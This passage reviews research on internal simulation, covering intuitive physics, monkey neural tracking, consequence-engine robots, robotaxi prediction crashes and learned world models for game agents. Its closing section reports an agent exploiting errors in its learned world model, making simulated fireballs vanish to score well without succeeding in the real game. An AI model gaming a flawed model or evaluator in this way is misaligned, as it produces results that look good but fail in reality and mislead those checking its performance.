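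The result fits the just-in-time model, in which one ball moves among fixed obstacles, but it fits less well with how people judge towers. If people can move only one object at a time in their heads, five runs of a ten-block tower would require up to 50 separate paths, and each block's path would depend on the others. People may treat the top of the tower as a single object, stop as soon as one block tips, or judge towers without this sort of imagery. Battaglia and colleagues' model moves every block in every run, so even if it predicts people's answers well, it probably simulates more movement than people do.

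In the experiments, people had to continue a motion in their minds and respond when it would have ended, so the results do not show how fast people can simulate when they need only the outcome. In the example, someone who could imagine each path at 1.7 times its natural speed could finish both in time, even one after the other. People evidently did not manage this, which suggests that they cannot easily speed up an imagined bouncing ball the way they speed up an imagined walk.

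### When the simulation gets long

If simulation is slow and can hold so little, people might stop using it when a problem takes too long. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*. They showed 43 students pictures of cups containing marbles and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before the first marble fell out. The pictures covered 54 combinations of cup shape, marble shape, marble size and filling level.

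Students guessed 8 degrees too high on average when the correct angle was below about 65 degrees, and 10 degrees too low when it was above. Below 65 degrees, a noisy simulation that tilts the cup at a steady speed matched the guesses well, with a correlation of 0.89, but it could not produce the low guesses above that angle. There, a simple rule that adds up fixed weights for cup shape, filling level, marble size and marble shape, without simulating the tilt, did better, with a correlation of 0.84.

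| Model, across all 54 cups | Correlation with guesses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0.77 | 17.5 degrees |
| Rule only | 0.73 | 12.1 degrees |
| Simulation up to 68 degrees, then the rule | 0.83 | 10.0 degrees |

Li and colleagues interpret the change as a switch from simulation to a rule when simulation would take too long. Their study makes a switch plausible but does not establish one. They calculated how long students simulated, rather than measuring it, using a model in which tilting a cup twice as far takes twice as long. People who avoid extreme answers would also guess too high for small angles and too low for large ones, without switching methods. The combined model also had more adjustable parameters than either model alone, and the researchers judged it on the same data they had fitted it to.

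Other work gives some support for this kind of switch. Battaglia and colleagues had suggested that people fall back on rules when a simulation would need too much time or precision. In *Overhang Tower* (2026), people built a tower that reached as far sideways as possible without falling. Simulation best described their predictions early on, but when their mental resources were strained, they changed how they both predicted and planned. *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics* likewise argues that people need both simulation and rules. If so, they also need a quick way to choose between them.

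### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

Some psychologists doubt that people normally use simulation, even for simple events. Their favourite example is a fielder running to catch a high ball. The fielder can watch the ball and run so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without estimating the ball's speed, its angle and the wind to predict where it will land.

The rule works because of simple geometry. Suppose a falling ball is 20 metres above the fielder's eyes and 20 metres away along the ground, so the fielder looks up at 45 degrees. To keep that angle, the fielder must be 10 metres from the point below the ball when it is 10 metres up, and 2 metres away when it is 2 metres up. When the ball reaches eye level, the distance is zero and the fielder is there to catch it. The fielder does not need to know in advance where that will happen.

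Keeping the gaze angle constant works for a ball that is already coming down. In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman worked out a related rule that covers the whole flight. If air resistance is ignored, a fielder standing where the ball will land sees the tangent of the gaze angle rise at a steady rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should run back. If the rise slows down, the fielder should run forward. McLeod and Dienes filmed people catching balls in 1993 and found that they ran at speeds that kept the rate roughly steady.

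The ability to catch a ball is therefore weak evidence that people simulate its flight, even though the task involves gravity, speed and a moving target. The rule needs only one measurement, corrects itself continuously and works in wind without the fielder having to estimate it. The brain may still use a forward model of the fielder's arm to close the hand at the right moment.

But the rule works only while the fielder can see the ball. It cannot help someone decide where to stand before the ball is hit, or whether to put another plate on a pile. Battaglia and colleagues object that a mind that relied only on such rules would need many of them, and a way to choose the right one in an unfamiliar scene. A simulation can answer many different questions about the same tower. The rules therefore best explain how people respond to events already in progress, while simulation has its clearest advantage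 when people compare actions they have not yet taken.

### Tracking a hidden ball in the brain

A gaze rule cannot guide a catch while the ball is out of sight, so *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025) used a hidden ball to look for simulation in monkeys' brains. The monkeys played a version of the computer game Pong, using a joystick to move a paddle up and down to intercept a ball. The ball was visible at first, then passed behind a large rectangle and stayed hidden until it reached the paddle's side of the screen. Sometimes it bounced off the top or bottom wall. The monkeys did about as well with new starting positions and speeds as with familiar ones, so they had not just memorised where to put the paddle.

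The researchers recorded 1,889 neurons in two monkeys, in a region near the top of the frontal cortex. From the combined activity they could estimate the ball's position throughout its flight. The estimates correlated with the ball's real position at 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically, and were not significantly worse while the ball was hidden. Eye and hand movements could have produced a similar signal, because the monkeys tended to look towards the hidden ball. After the researchers accounted for those movements, correlations of more than 0.6 remained. They also trained artificial neural networks on the game. Networks built to simulate the ball had activity more like the monkeys' than networks that were not.

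This is more direct evidence of step-by-step simulation than a person's final answer, because the activity followed the ball between its disappearance and its arrival. The horizontal figure is weaker evidence, since the ball moved steadily across the screen and a signal that only tracked elapsed time would also have predicted that position fairly well. Vertical position is a harder test because it varied more from trial to trial and the ball could reverse vertical direction after a bounce. As with replay in rats, researchers would have to disturb this activity to show that the monkeys used it to move the paddle.

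Most of the evidence in people comes from brain scans. Fischer and colleagues reported in 2016 that regions of the frontal and parietal cortex were more active when people judged where a tower would fall than when they judged the colours of its blocks. In 2025, Pramod and colleagues found that the pattern of activity in these regions differed depending on whether objects were touching, and that a pattern similar to the one for touching objects appeared when people could see that contact was about to happen. So these regions seem to carry some information about the predicted event. But such scans measure changes in blood flow over several seconds, which is too slow to follow a falling block moment to moment.

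The monkeys' neural activity could follow the ball from moment to moment, but at the ball's own speed, a speed-up of 1. That is fast enough to intercept one ball, but to choose between several actions, an animal would have to run the prediction ahead of the event, perhaps several times. The Pong task gave the monkeys no reason to do that.

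## A small robot that carries a simulator of itself

Engineers can record every rollout in a robot they build, whereas researchers have to infer rollouts in people and animals from choices or brain activity. The corridor robot in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* has a *consequence engine*, a program that tests each possible next action in a simulation of the robot, its surroundings and nearby robots. Winfield describes the robot as an artificial Popperian creature, in Dennett's sense, in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014).

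### One cycle of the consequence engine

The robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine. About twice a second, it went through this cycle:

1. Cameras track reflective markers on every robot and supply its position and heading.
2. The engine copies these positions into Stage, an off-the-shelf robot simulator. Stage already contains the walls, the robots' sensors and the same control code that the real robots run.
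3. For each candidate action, such as driving to a particular point, Stage simulates what all the robots would do over roughly the next 10 seconds. The simulated robots turn away from walls and from each other, as the real ones do.
4. The engine labels the action dangerous if another robot comes within 22 centimetres at any moment.
5. Every action has a base value, which is higher for points nearer the goal. The engine subtracts a very large penalty from the dangerous ones, and the robot starts on the action with the highest total.

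Suppose driving ahead has a base value of 8, veering left 6 and stopping 2. If driving ahead would bring the robot too close to another robot, a penalty of 800 lowers that action's score to −792, and the robot veers left. Half a second later, the engine discards all its results and starts again.

A Robohub post with the same title as the paper, *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, gives 34 possible next actions, though the paper describes grids of 18 and 30 destinations. To simulate 34 actions for 10 seconds each in half a second, Stage would have to run 680 times faster than real time, slightly above its limit of 600. In the physical trials, the engine ignored distant destinations and averaged 9.1 rollouts per cycle, simulating between 7.5 and 15 seconds ahead. If an action looked safe, the engine simulated it 50% further ahead in the next cycle, and if it looked dangerous,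 the engine shortened the horizon by 20% and tried again at once. Even if every rollout covered 15 seconds, Stage would need to run only about 274 times faster than real time.

Each rollout followed a single action to the end and left out any later changes of course. The real robot could change its action every half second, or 20 times in 10 seconds. With 34 options each time, covering every possible sequence would have taken 34²⁰ rollouts, or about 4 × 10³⁰.

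The simulator, Stage, ran on a laptop rather than on the robot itself, because it needed more computing power than the robot's small onboard computer had. The laptop was an ordinary one with a 1.6 GHz processor, connected to the robot over WiFi.

### The corridor experiment

The robot had to travel 2 metres along a corridor 1 metre wide. Five other e-pucks, standing in for pedestrians absorbed in their phones, started in random places and drove straight ahead, turning only to avoid obstacles. For comparison, the robot also made the journey without the engine, heading straight for the goal and swerving only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. Blum and colleagues ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times entirely in simulation, using the same starting positions for both versions.

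| Condition | Time to goal | Distance driven | Time with another robot within 22 cm | Rollouts per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, reactive only | 19.6 s | 1.93 m | 25.2% | 0 |
| Real, with engine | 31.6 s | 2.65 m | 2.0% | 9.1 |
| Simulated, reactive only | 25.3 s | 1.93 m | 22.3% | 0 |
| Simulated, with engine | 35.8 s | 2.45 m | 0.3% | 8.6 |

With the engine, the real robot took 61% longer and drove 37% further, but it spent about 0.6 seconds of an average journey too close to another robot, instead of about 5 seconds. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, writes that the likelihood of coming too close fell to zero, but that is nearly true only of the simulated trials. In those trials, Stage both moved the robots and predicted their movements for the engine, so the predictions weren't tested against the physical world. The remaining danger was about six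 times as high with real robots as in simulation.

The comparison also favours the engine because its robot used camera measurements of the other robots' positions, while the reactive robot sensed only what was almost touching it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better information rather than simulation. A fairer comparison would give the reactive robot the same measurements and a simple rule to steer away from any robot within, say, 30 centimetres. Unlike the engine, this rule could not anticipate that two other robots were about to meet and that one would turn into the reactive robot's path. The trials do not show how much this ability to anticipate helped.

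### When the other robots do not drive straight on

The engine predicted the other robots well because it had a copy of their control code. To measure the remaining error, Blum and colleagues let six robots drive for 489 seconds and compared their paths with the predictions. The error grew as the engine predicted further ahead, but most of it probably came from the cameras, whose coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees relative to the arena. In an arena 2.2 metres long, that rotation shifts each end by nearly 6 centimetres, so the simulated robots met walls in slightly the wrong places.

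The error can be much larger when the other robot is also planning. Winfield describes an experiment in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each predicting that the other would keep going straight unless it met an obstacle. In four of five runs, they passed without trouble. In the other, both turned into each other's path at the same moment and did a brief "dance", like two pedestrians on a pavement, before getting past.

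The robots recovered because they soon detected that the prediction was wrong and made a new one. This works only if nothing moves too far between cycles, which are half a second apart. In that time, an e-puck at full speed covers 5 centimetres, well within the 22-centimetre safety distance, but a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 70 centimetres.

Another remedy is to update the model of the other agent when there is evidence about its intentions. In some later experiments, the robot called out "danger!" to a robot representing a person. If that robot replied that it had understood, the first robot stopped treating it as unaware of the danger and did not intervene. Real people are harder to model. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with set patterns of movement and basic reactions.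 If simulated people always step aside, a planner could come to rely on it, and that kind of mistake is more dangerous on a road.

### The robot that dithered

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), an earlier experiment, used the engine to protect a second e-puck, which represented a person. The second robot drove straight towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that it could not detect. The first robot could save it only by moving into its path, so that the second robot's obstacle avoidance would make it turn aside.

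To explain the principle, the researchers score danger as 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the robot stands still, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it moves into the person's path, both score 4. The robot should choose the action least dangerous for the person, and consider its own safety only when all actions are equally safe for the person. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that the working program approximated this rule with a weighted sum. When only one robot was in danger, the rescuer saved it every time.

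The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once, both the same distance from it. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that in 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It usually had time to save at least one, but it sometimes started towards one robot, turned towards the other almost immediately, and reached neither.

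The engine correctly predicted that both robots were heading for the hole. The loop failed at the next stage, when the rescuer chose between two actions with almost equal scores. Suppose heading for the first robot scores 50.2 and heading for the second scores 50.0. Half a second later, a small change in position makes the scores 50.1 and 50.3, and the rescuer turns around. The engine kept no record of its last choice and did not raise an action's score for progress already made. Its rollouts simulated the rescuer continuing with its chosen action, so they left out the time it would lose by turning back.

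Starting afresh every half second had helped the robot recover from bad predictions, but here it made the robot indecisive. A simple remedy would be to switch only if the new action is better by some margin, such as 2 points, though too large a margin would make the robot slow to react to real changes. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two robots because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. But the robot could have followed a rule to finish the rescue it had already begun without ranking one life above another.

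The dithering also appeared with small humanoid NAO robots. In three of five trials, the rescuer first moved towards one robot and then switched to the other. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), the NAO version tested only a limited sample of the possible actions, a compromise that most such systems make in some form to act in time.

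Dennis and colleagues tried to prove that a consequence engine would choose correctly. They rewrote it for a grid of 25 squares and used a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events. They proved that the robot always reached its own goal, and that a person in danger never fell into the hole if the robot had a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof also assumes that the simulator's predictions are correct, so the robot can still choose the wrong action if the simulator puts the hole in the wrong place.

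### The gap between simulation and reality

Engineers call the difference between a simulated environment and the real one the *reality gap*. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well the same controller does in simulation and in reality. For the corridor robot, the performance gap in the share of time it spent too close to others was 1.7 percentage points.

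Hand-built simulators leave things out to run quickly. They usually treat bodies as rigid, although real robot limbs bend and vibrate. They simplify friction and contact and rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors weaker than predicted. Even with perfect equations, a simulator that advances in time steps makes small errors that accumulate. Smaller steps reduce these errors but take longer to compute.

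Some of these errors do no harm. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) used MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator, to plan movements for four-legged robots and a full-sized humanoid 50 times a second. The simulated feet sank slightly into the floor, which caused no trouble on the real robots. But with the default settings, the simulated feet also slipped when a robot was standing still, and the planner responded with jerky commands that could have been dangerous. The researchers changed one setting to reduce the slipping, but this doubled the time needed for each plan to about 20 milliseconds, the most that 50 plans a second allow.

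Other errors have larger effects. In *Approximating Global Contact-Implicit MPC via Sampling and Local Complementarity* (2025), a robot pushing an object into target positions took an average of 49 seconds in simulation and 109 on real hardware. *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) traces some of its robot's errors to a model that ignored motor friction and placed the centre of mass too far forward.

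Hand-built simulators still have an advantage over learned ones because the designer can include events that rarely appear in the data. *Internal simulation of perception* (Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow, 2005) describes simulated robots that learned to predict their own sensor readings and then drove using only those predictions. The front sensors responded so seldom that the robots learned to predict no change in them, and so failed to turn in time at the end of a corridor. Stage, being hand-built, includes the wall from the start and does not have to learn about it from those rare readings.

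### Correcting the simulator

Replanning reduces the effects of a wrong simulator, but a robot can also use prediction errors to correct the simulator itself. If the simulator predicts that a command will move the robot 50 centimetres and it repeatedly moves 45, the robot can reduce the simulated wheel speed by 10%. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes methods that continually re-estimate quantities such as a robot's inertia and the stiffness of its contacts while it walks. Winfield and colleagues cite an example from 2006, a four-legged robot built by Bongard and others. After its body was damaged, the robot learned a new model of its own shape and used it to recover.

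*Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers* (2026) instead proposes using feedback to estimate the disturbance and compensate for it. This works even if the planner can run the simulator but not inspect its equations.

These methods adjust numbers, but sometimes the simulator lacks a whole mechanism. In *SimEX* (2026), an AI coding agent replays a real robot's attempt in simulation and compares the two. If the simulation does not reproduce what mattered, the agent edits the simulator and replays the attempt again. It then uses the corrected simulator to test possible repairs before the next real attempt. Matching one attempt does not prove that the agent has found the right cause. A robot may have moved too slowly because of a weak battery or a soft floor, and if the simulator models the wrong cause, its predictions will be wrong on a different floor.

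### Checking a route on another planet

Space robots have stronger reasons to simulate before acting, because they may be out of contact for long periods and nobody can pick them up if they fall over. They also often have time to stand still and compute. In *On-Board Simulator for Autonomy Enhancement in Robotic Space Missions*, Domínguez, Schwendner and Kirchner propose that a robot simulate its planned paths in detail before driving them.

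They tested the idea on two simulated robots, one with six legs and one with both wheels and legs. Each had to visit as many of seven places as possible, on terrain simulated from an aerial image. The ordinary planner assumed that a robot could go straight between any two places. The on-board simulator tried all 42 paths, counting each direction separately because a robot may manage a path one way and not the other. It removed the paths that failed, and the planner searched for a route among the rest.

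In the simulations, one of the seven places was out of reach for both robots. The six-legged robot also could not reach two others from its starting point, although it could have travelled back from them. Without the check, the planner would have sent the robots down paths that led to dead ends or falls. But both the checks and the mission were simulated, so the test could not measure how often a path that passed the check would fail on real ground.

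The follow-up, *Internal Simulation for Autonomous Robot Exploration of Lava Tubes* (Domínguez, Arnold and colleagues, 2018), used a real cave. The robot had to build the model of its surroundings as it explored, and all the software ran on board. The team, from the German research centre DFKI, chose a lava tube because it resembled caves that robots might explore on other worlds. DFKI held the final field tests in 2017. In a cave, the simulator can only be as good as the map, so a hole that the robot's sensors miss will be missing from every rollout.

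## A robotaxi that mispredicted an articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. Its software had predicted that the bus would keep moving forward, but the bus was slowing down. No one was injured, but Cruise filed a recall with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and published an explanation. Together they give an unusually clear account of how a wrong prediction made a planner act too late.

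### How a self-driving car plans

A self-driving car follows much the same cycle as the corridor robot with its consequence engine. It uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to track the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it. It predicts where each will go over the next few seconds and picks a motion that stays clear of those paths.

The corridor robot had a copy of the other robots' control code, but a car has no equivalent for a bus driver. The car has to infer the driver's next move from the bus's position, speed and recent path and the layout of the road, usually with a model trained on recorded traffic. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) categorizes the many methods that engineers have tried and concludes that gaps remain.

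A car that replans ten times a second, looks 8 seconds ahead and compares 50 possible motions would have to run its simulation 4,000 times faster than real time if it simulated the whole scene separately for each motion. If it predicts everyone else's paths once per cycle and checks all 50 motions against them, it needs to run only 80 times faster. This shortcut assumes that other road users will do the same thing whatever the car does. That is reasonable for a bus ahead in the same lane, whose driver hardly reacts to the car behind, but much less so when two vehicles are heading for the same gap.

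### The collision

The articulated bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus was pulling out of a bus stop in front of the taxi, which at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the taxi's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then began to slow down, but the software kept predicting that the hidden front was moving forward with the traffic and that the rear would follow it, so the taxi started braking too late.

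The error could happen only if both sections of the bus were visible at first, the rear section then completely hid the front, and the bus slowed down close to the taxi within the next few seconds. Modeling the bus as able to bend probably made the prediction worse, because software that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle would have used only that section's own movement, and the rear section was slowing.

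Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and updated every vehicle on 25 March, two days after the crash. The recall it filed on 3 April covered 300 vehicles that already had the new software. In *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". Cruise did not explain in either document what the update changed.

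Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, gave a different account in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that the model estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that had detected the bus correctly. Cruise's recall report includes neither claim, and Cruise maintained that the software had recognised the bus as articulated. But in both accounts, the software relied on a prediction even though it had a good measurement of the rear of the bus.

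Vogt argued that the fault was exceptionally rare. Cruise's cars had driven over a million miles without a driver, no other crash had the same cause, and simulations suggested that similar crashes were extremely unlikely. The faulty software had been in use for only the last ten weeks, which weakens the mileage as evidence. The simulations are better evidence if the simulated buses moved like real ones.

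### What a one-second delay costs

Cruise did not publish the taxi's speed before braking or its distance from the bus, so the numbers here are only an illustration. A taxi follows 6 metres behind a bus, both moving at 9 metres a second (about 20 mph). The bus brakes, slowing by 3 metres a second every second, and stops after 3 seconds. The taxi can brake equally hard, but it does not begin braking while its software predicts that the bus will keep its speed.

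| Taxi starts braking | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 m | Stops 6 m behind the bus |
| After 0.5 s | 4.5 m | Stops 1.5 m behind the bus |
| After 1 s | 9 m | Hits the bus while travelling at 4.5 m/s (10 mph) |

The taxi loses stopping distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay, so a one-second delay takes away 9 metres at 20 mph and about 18 metres at 40 mph. The prediction error that causes the delay is much smaller, since after one second the bus is only 1.5 metres behind where the software expected it to be. A model can therefore have a small average position error and still be dangerous if its errors come when another vehicle starts to brake.

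Harder braking can make up for some of the delay. If the taxi brakes twice as hard as the bus, it can start up to about 1.4 seconds late and still avoid a collision. If it starts later than that, braking that hard won't prevent the collision, even if its prediction is perfect by then.

### Why new measurements did not correct the prediction in time

The taxi could still detect the rear of the bus, so replanning should have helped. It did help when Dierking and colleagues' robot arm planned how to push a block using slightly wrong values for mass and friction. If the block moved less than predicted, the next plan started from its measured position.

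Cruise's account suggests that the software predicted the movement of the bus's rear from the expected path of its front, which was hidden from the taxi. A new measurement could then correct the estimate of the rear's current position without changing the prediction of where it would go next. In the illustration, the bus has slowed to 7.5 metres a second after half a second. A planner that starts from this speed predicts that the rear will travel at most 7.5 metres in the next second, while one that relies on the front's expected path still predicts 9.

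This error involved two of the four places where a planner can go wrong. The software had the wrong starting state for the front of the bus, and its transition model carried that error into its prediction for the rear. Running the same planner twice as often would probably have changed little, because each new plan would have contained the same assumption.

The measurements contained the information needed to correct the prediction. The two sections of the bus are joined, so the rear can't keep slowing down while the front drives on. If the software had compared its earlier predictions of the rear with the rear's actual movement, the growing difference would have been evidence that the front was slowing too. The taxi eventually braked, so replanning may have made the impact less severe. But replanning is a reliable safeguard only if the software can use new measurements to reject the assumption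 behind a prediction while there is still room to stop.

### The bus that Google's car expected to give way

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, hit a bus after wrongly predicting what the bus driver would do. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, describes the crash in *Scenes from the streets* (2016). The car had moved to the right of a wide lane to prepare for a turn, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. It stopped, let some vehicles pass, then edged back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph and struck the side of a bus passing at 15 mph. The car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it.

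Google's test driver was watching the bus in the mirror and made the same prediction. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (2016), the collision came three seconds later. In that time, a bus at 15 mph covers about 20 metres and a car at 2 mph covers less than 3. A car moving that slowly can stop within a few tens of centimetres, so Google's car had far more opportunity to correct its mistake than Cruise's taxi did. If the bus kept a steady speed, each new measurement was further evidence that it would not yield.

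The bus driver's behaviour also depended on what the driver expected the car to do. Google supposed that the driver had assumed the car would stay where it was. Two of Winfield's robots got in each other's way for a similar reason, when each predicted that the other would go straight. A planner that predicts other road users' behaviour only once per cycle cannot capture this dependence, because the bus may slow for a car that pulls out decisively but not for one that creeps.

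Google reviewed the crash and thousands of variations of it in a simulator. It then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This should make the same mistake rarer, but a car that never expected other vehicles to yield could be stuck behind the sandbags for a long time.

### Prediction errors in later recalls

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, attributes the fault to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. As with the bus, the software had to predict how one body would move while attached to another. Cars in a fleet share the same model,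 so a situation that is rare for any one car can cause several crashes if it persists, as it did here.

A recent example involved an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reports that a car approached slowly from the side, and the robotaxi slowed and steered right, predicting that the car would continue forward. The car stopped instead, and the two collided. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes "an inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle emerging from a driveway would enter the robotaxi's lane. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, so it resumed service on slower routes while it tested a correction. It had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

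In both the Cruise and Zoox crashes, the software wrongly predicted that a moving vehicle would keep moving. Cruise's taxi responded too late, while the Zoox robotaxi had already begun steering around where it expected the other vehicle to go. Swerving depends more on a correct prediction than braking does, because a path that would pass safely behind a moving car can hit a stopped one.

Other documents describe similar behaviour without identifying its cause. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose self-driving cars have a person supervising from the driver's seat. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for stopped or slow-moving ones. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers 223 vehicles, refers to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers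 with high confidence". These descriptions fit a prediction error, but the cars might instead have failed to detect the other vehicles or accepted too small a safety margin. Avride's remedy included a rule that prevents lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict.

### Safeguards

A planner can prepare for several possible motions of another vehicle instead of only the most likely one. Suppose the software gives a bus a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of braking. Keeping speed carries no penalty if the bus drives on and a penalty of 100 points if it brakes, while slowing slightly carries a penalty of 2 points either way. The expected penalty for keeping speed is 10 points, so the car slows slightly. It can speed up again half a second later if the bus has driven on.

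This safeguard depends on accurate probabilities. If the software gives braking only a 1% chance, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 1 point and the car does not slow down. An overconfident prediction, like the one in the Zoox recall, can therefore make a planner fail even when it considers every possibility.

A car that assumes the worst doesn't need accurate probabilities. As soon as the front of the bus went out of sight, Cruise's taxi could have assumed that it might be braking. More generally, a car can keep enough distance to stop in time even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible. If both vehicles travel at 9 metres a second and can brake equally hard, and the car takes half a second to respond, it needs a gap of at least 4.5 metres.

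But a car that assumed the worst about every place it couldn't see would hardly move, since a child could be standing behind any parked van. Too much caution can also cause crashes. NHTSA quotes an earlier Zoox recall, from March 2025, saying the software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". Zoox reports that motorcycles rear-ended two of its test vehicles in April 2024, one of which had braked too hard for a cyclist alongside. Robotaxis are still sometimes not cautious enough. In June 2026, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, an empty robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene before braking hard and stopping.

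A separate emergency brake can act when the main planner is wrong. The Zoox job advertisement *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* describes a collision avoidance system that runs in parallel with the main driving software. It uses raw sensor data to detect obstacles the vehicle is about to hit. Such a system can detect a bus in the way without predicting what its driver will do. It gives the most protection if it doesn't share the main planner's assumptions.

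Emergency braking may still come too late, as it did in a much more serious Cruise crash on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car in the next lane hit a pedestrian, who landed in the taxi's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi's own impact, its software had predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other. The pedestrian entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have prevented contact. A collision checker predicted the impact only 0.41 seconds ahead, and the taxi sent its braking command 0.16 seconds later. The taxi had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

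By then the software had largely lost track of the pedestrian and was braking because it detected occupied space ahead. It wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Almost as soon as the taxi stopped, it started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again.

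## Agents trained inside a learned model of a game

An agent can practise in a world model beforehand and then act in the real environment without running any rollouts, whereas a robotaxi makes its predictions while driving. Video games suit these experiments because researchers can compare an agent's score in the model with its score in the real game. In one experiment, an agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in its model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random.

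### Practising in predictions

That agent comes from the 2018 paper *World Models*, by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. It played a scene from the shooting game Doom in which the player moves left or right to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters on the far side of a room. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counted as solving the task.

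The agent had three parts:

1. An image encoder reduced each frame of the game to 64 numbers.
2. A prediction network took those numbers, the chosen action and its own memory of earlier frames, and predicted the 64 numbers for the next frame. It also predicted whether the player would die.
3. A controller multiplied the 64 numbers and the contents of the network's memory by a set of weights and added them up to choose a move. It had only 1,088 weights, compared with about 6 million in the other two parts.

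Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the encoder and the prediction network on them. They then trained the controller without the game. The controller chose a move, the network predicted the next 64 numbers, the controller responded to those with another move, and this continued until the network predicted the player's death. An evolutionary algorithm tested 64 controllers at a time, 16 games each, and based the next 64 on the most successful. If the average game lasts 900 steps, one round covers more than seven hours of play. The network could simulate this with less computation than Doom needed to run it, because the network did not have to draw images.

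The best controller survived for an average of 1,092 steps in the real game, although individual games varied widely. It ran no rollouts while playing. In the terms used for people and rats, it had learned a habit from simulated experience, much as replay might update an animal's stored values before the animal needs them.

The prediction network also helped when a controller was trained on the real game instead of the network's predictions. In Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing experiment, the controller averaged 632 points when it received only the encoder's description of the current frame. It averaged 906, above the 900 the task required, when it also received the network's memory, which contains information about what is likely to happen next.

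### Monsters that never fire

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball had begun to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom itself. The network had learned which frames tended to follow one another in random play, and the controller's unusual movements led to situations where the network's predictions were wrong in the player's favour. The controller could also read the network's memory, which made such errors easier to find, just as a human player would have an advantage if the game displayed its internal variables.

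This is *model exploitation*, in which a planner tends to choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode and describes the agent as optimising against a neural network's quirks.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the simulation more random. The prediction network gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how often the simulation follows an unlikely one. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

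| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

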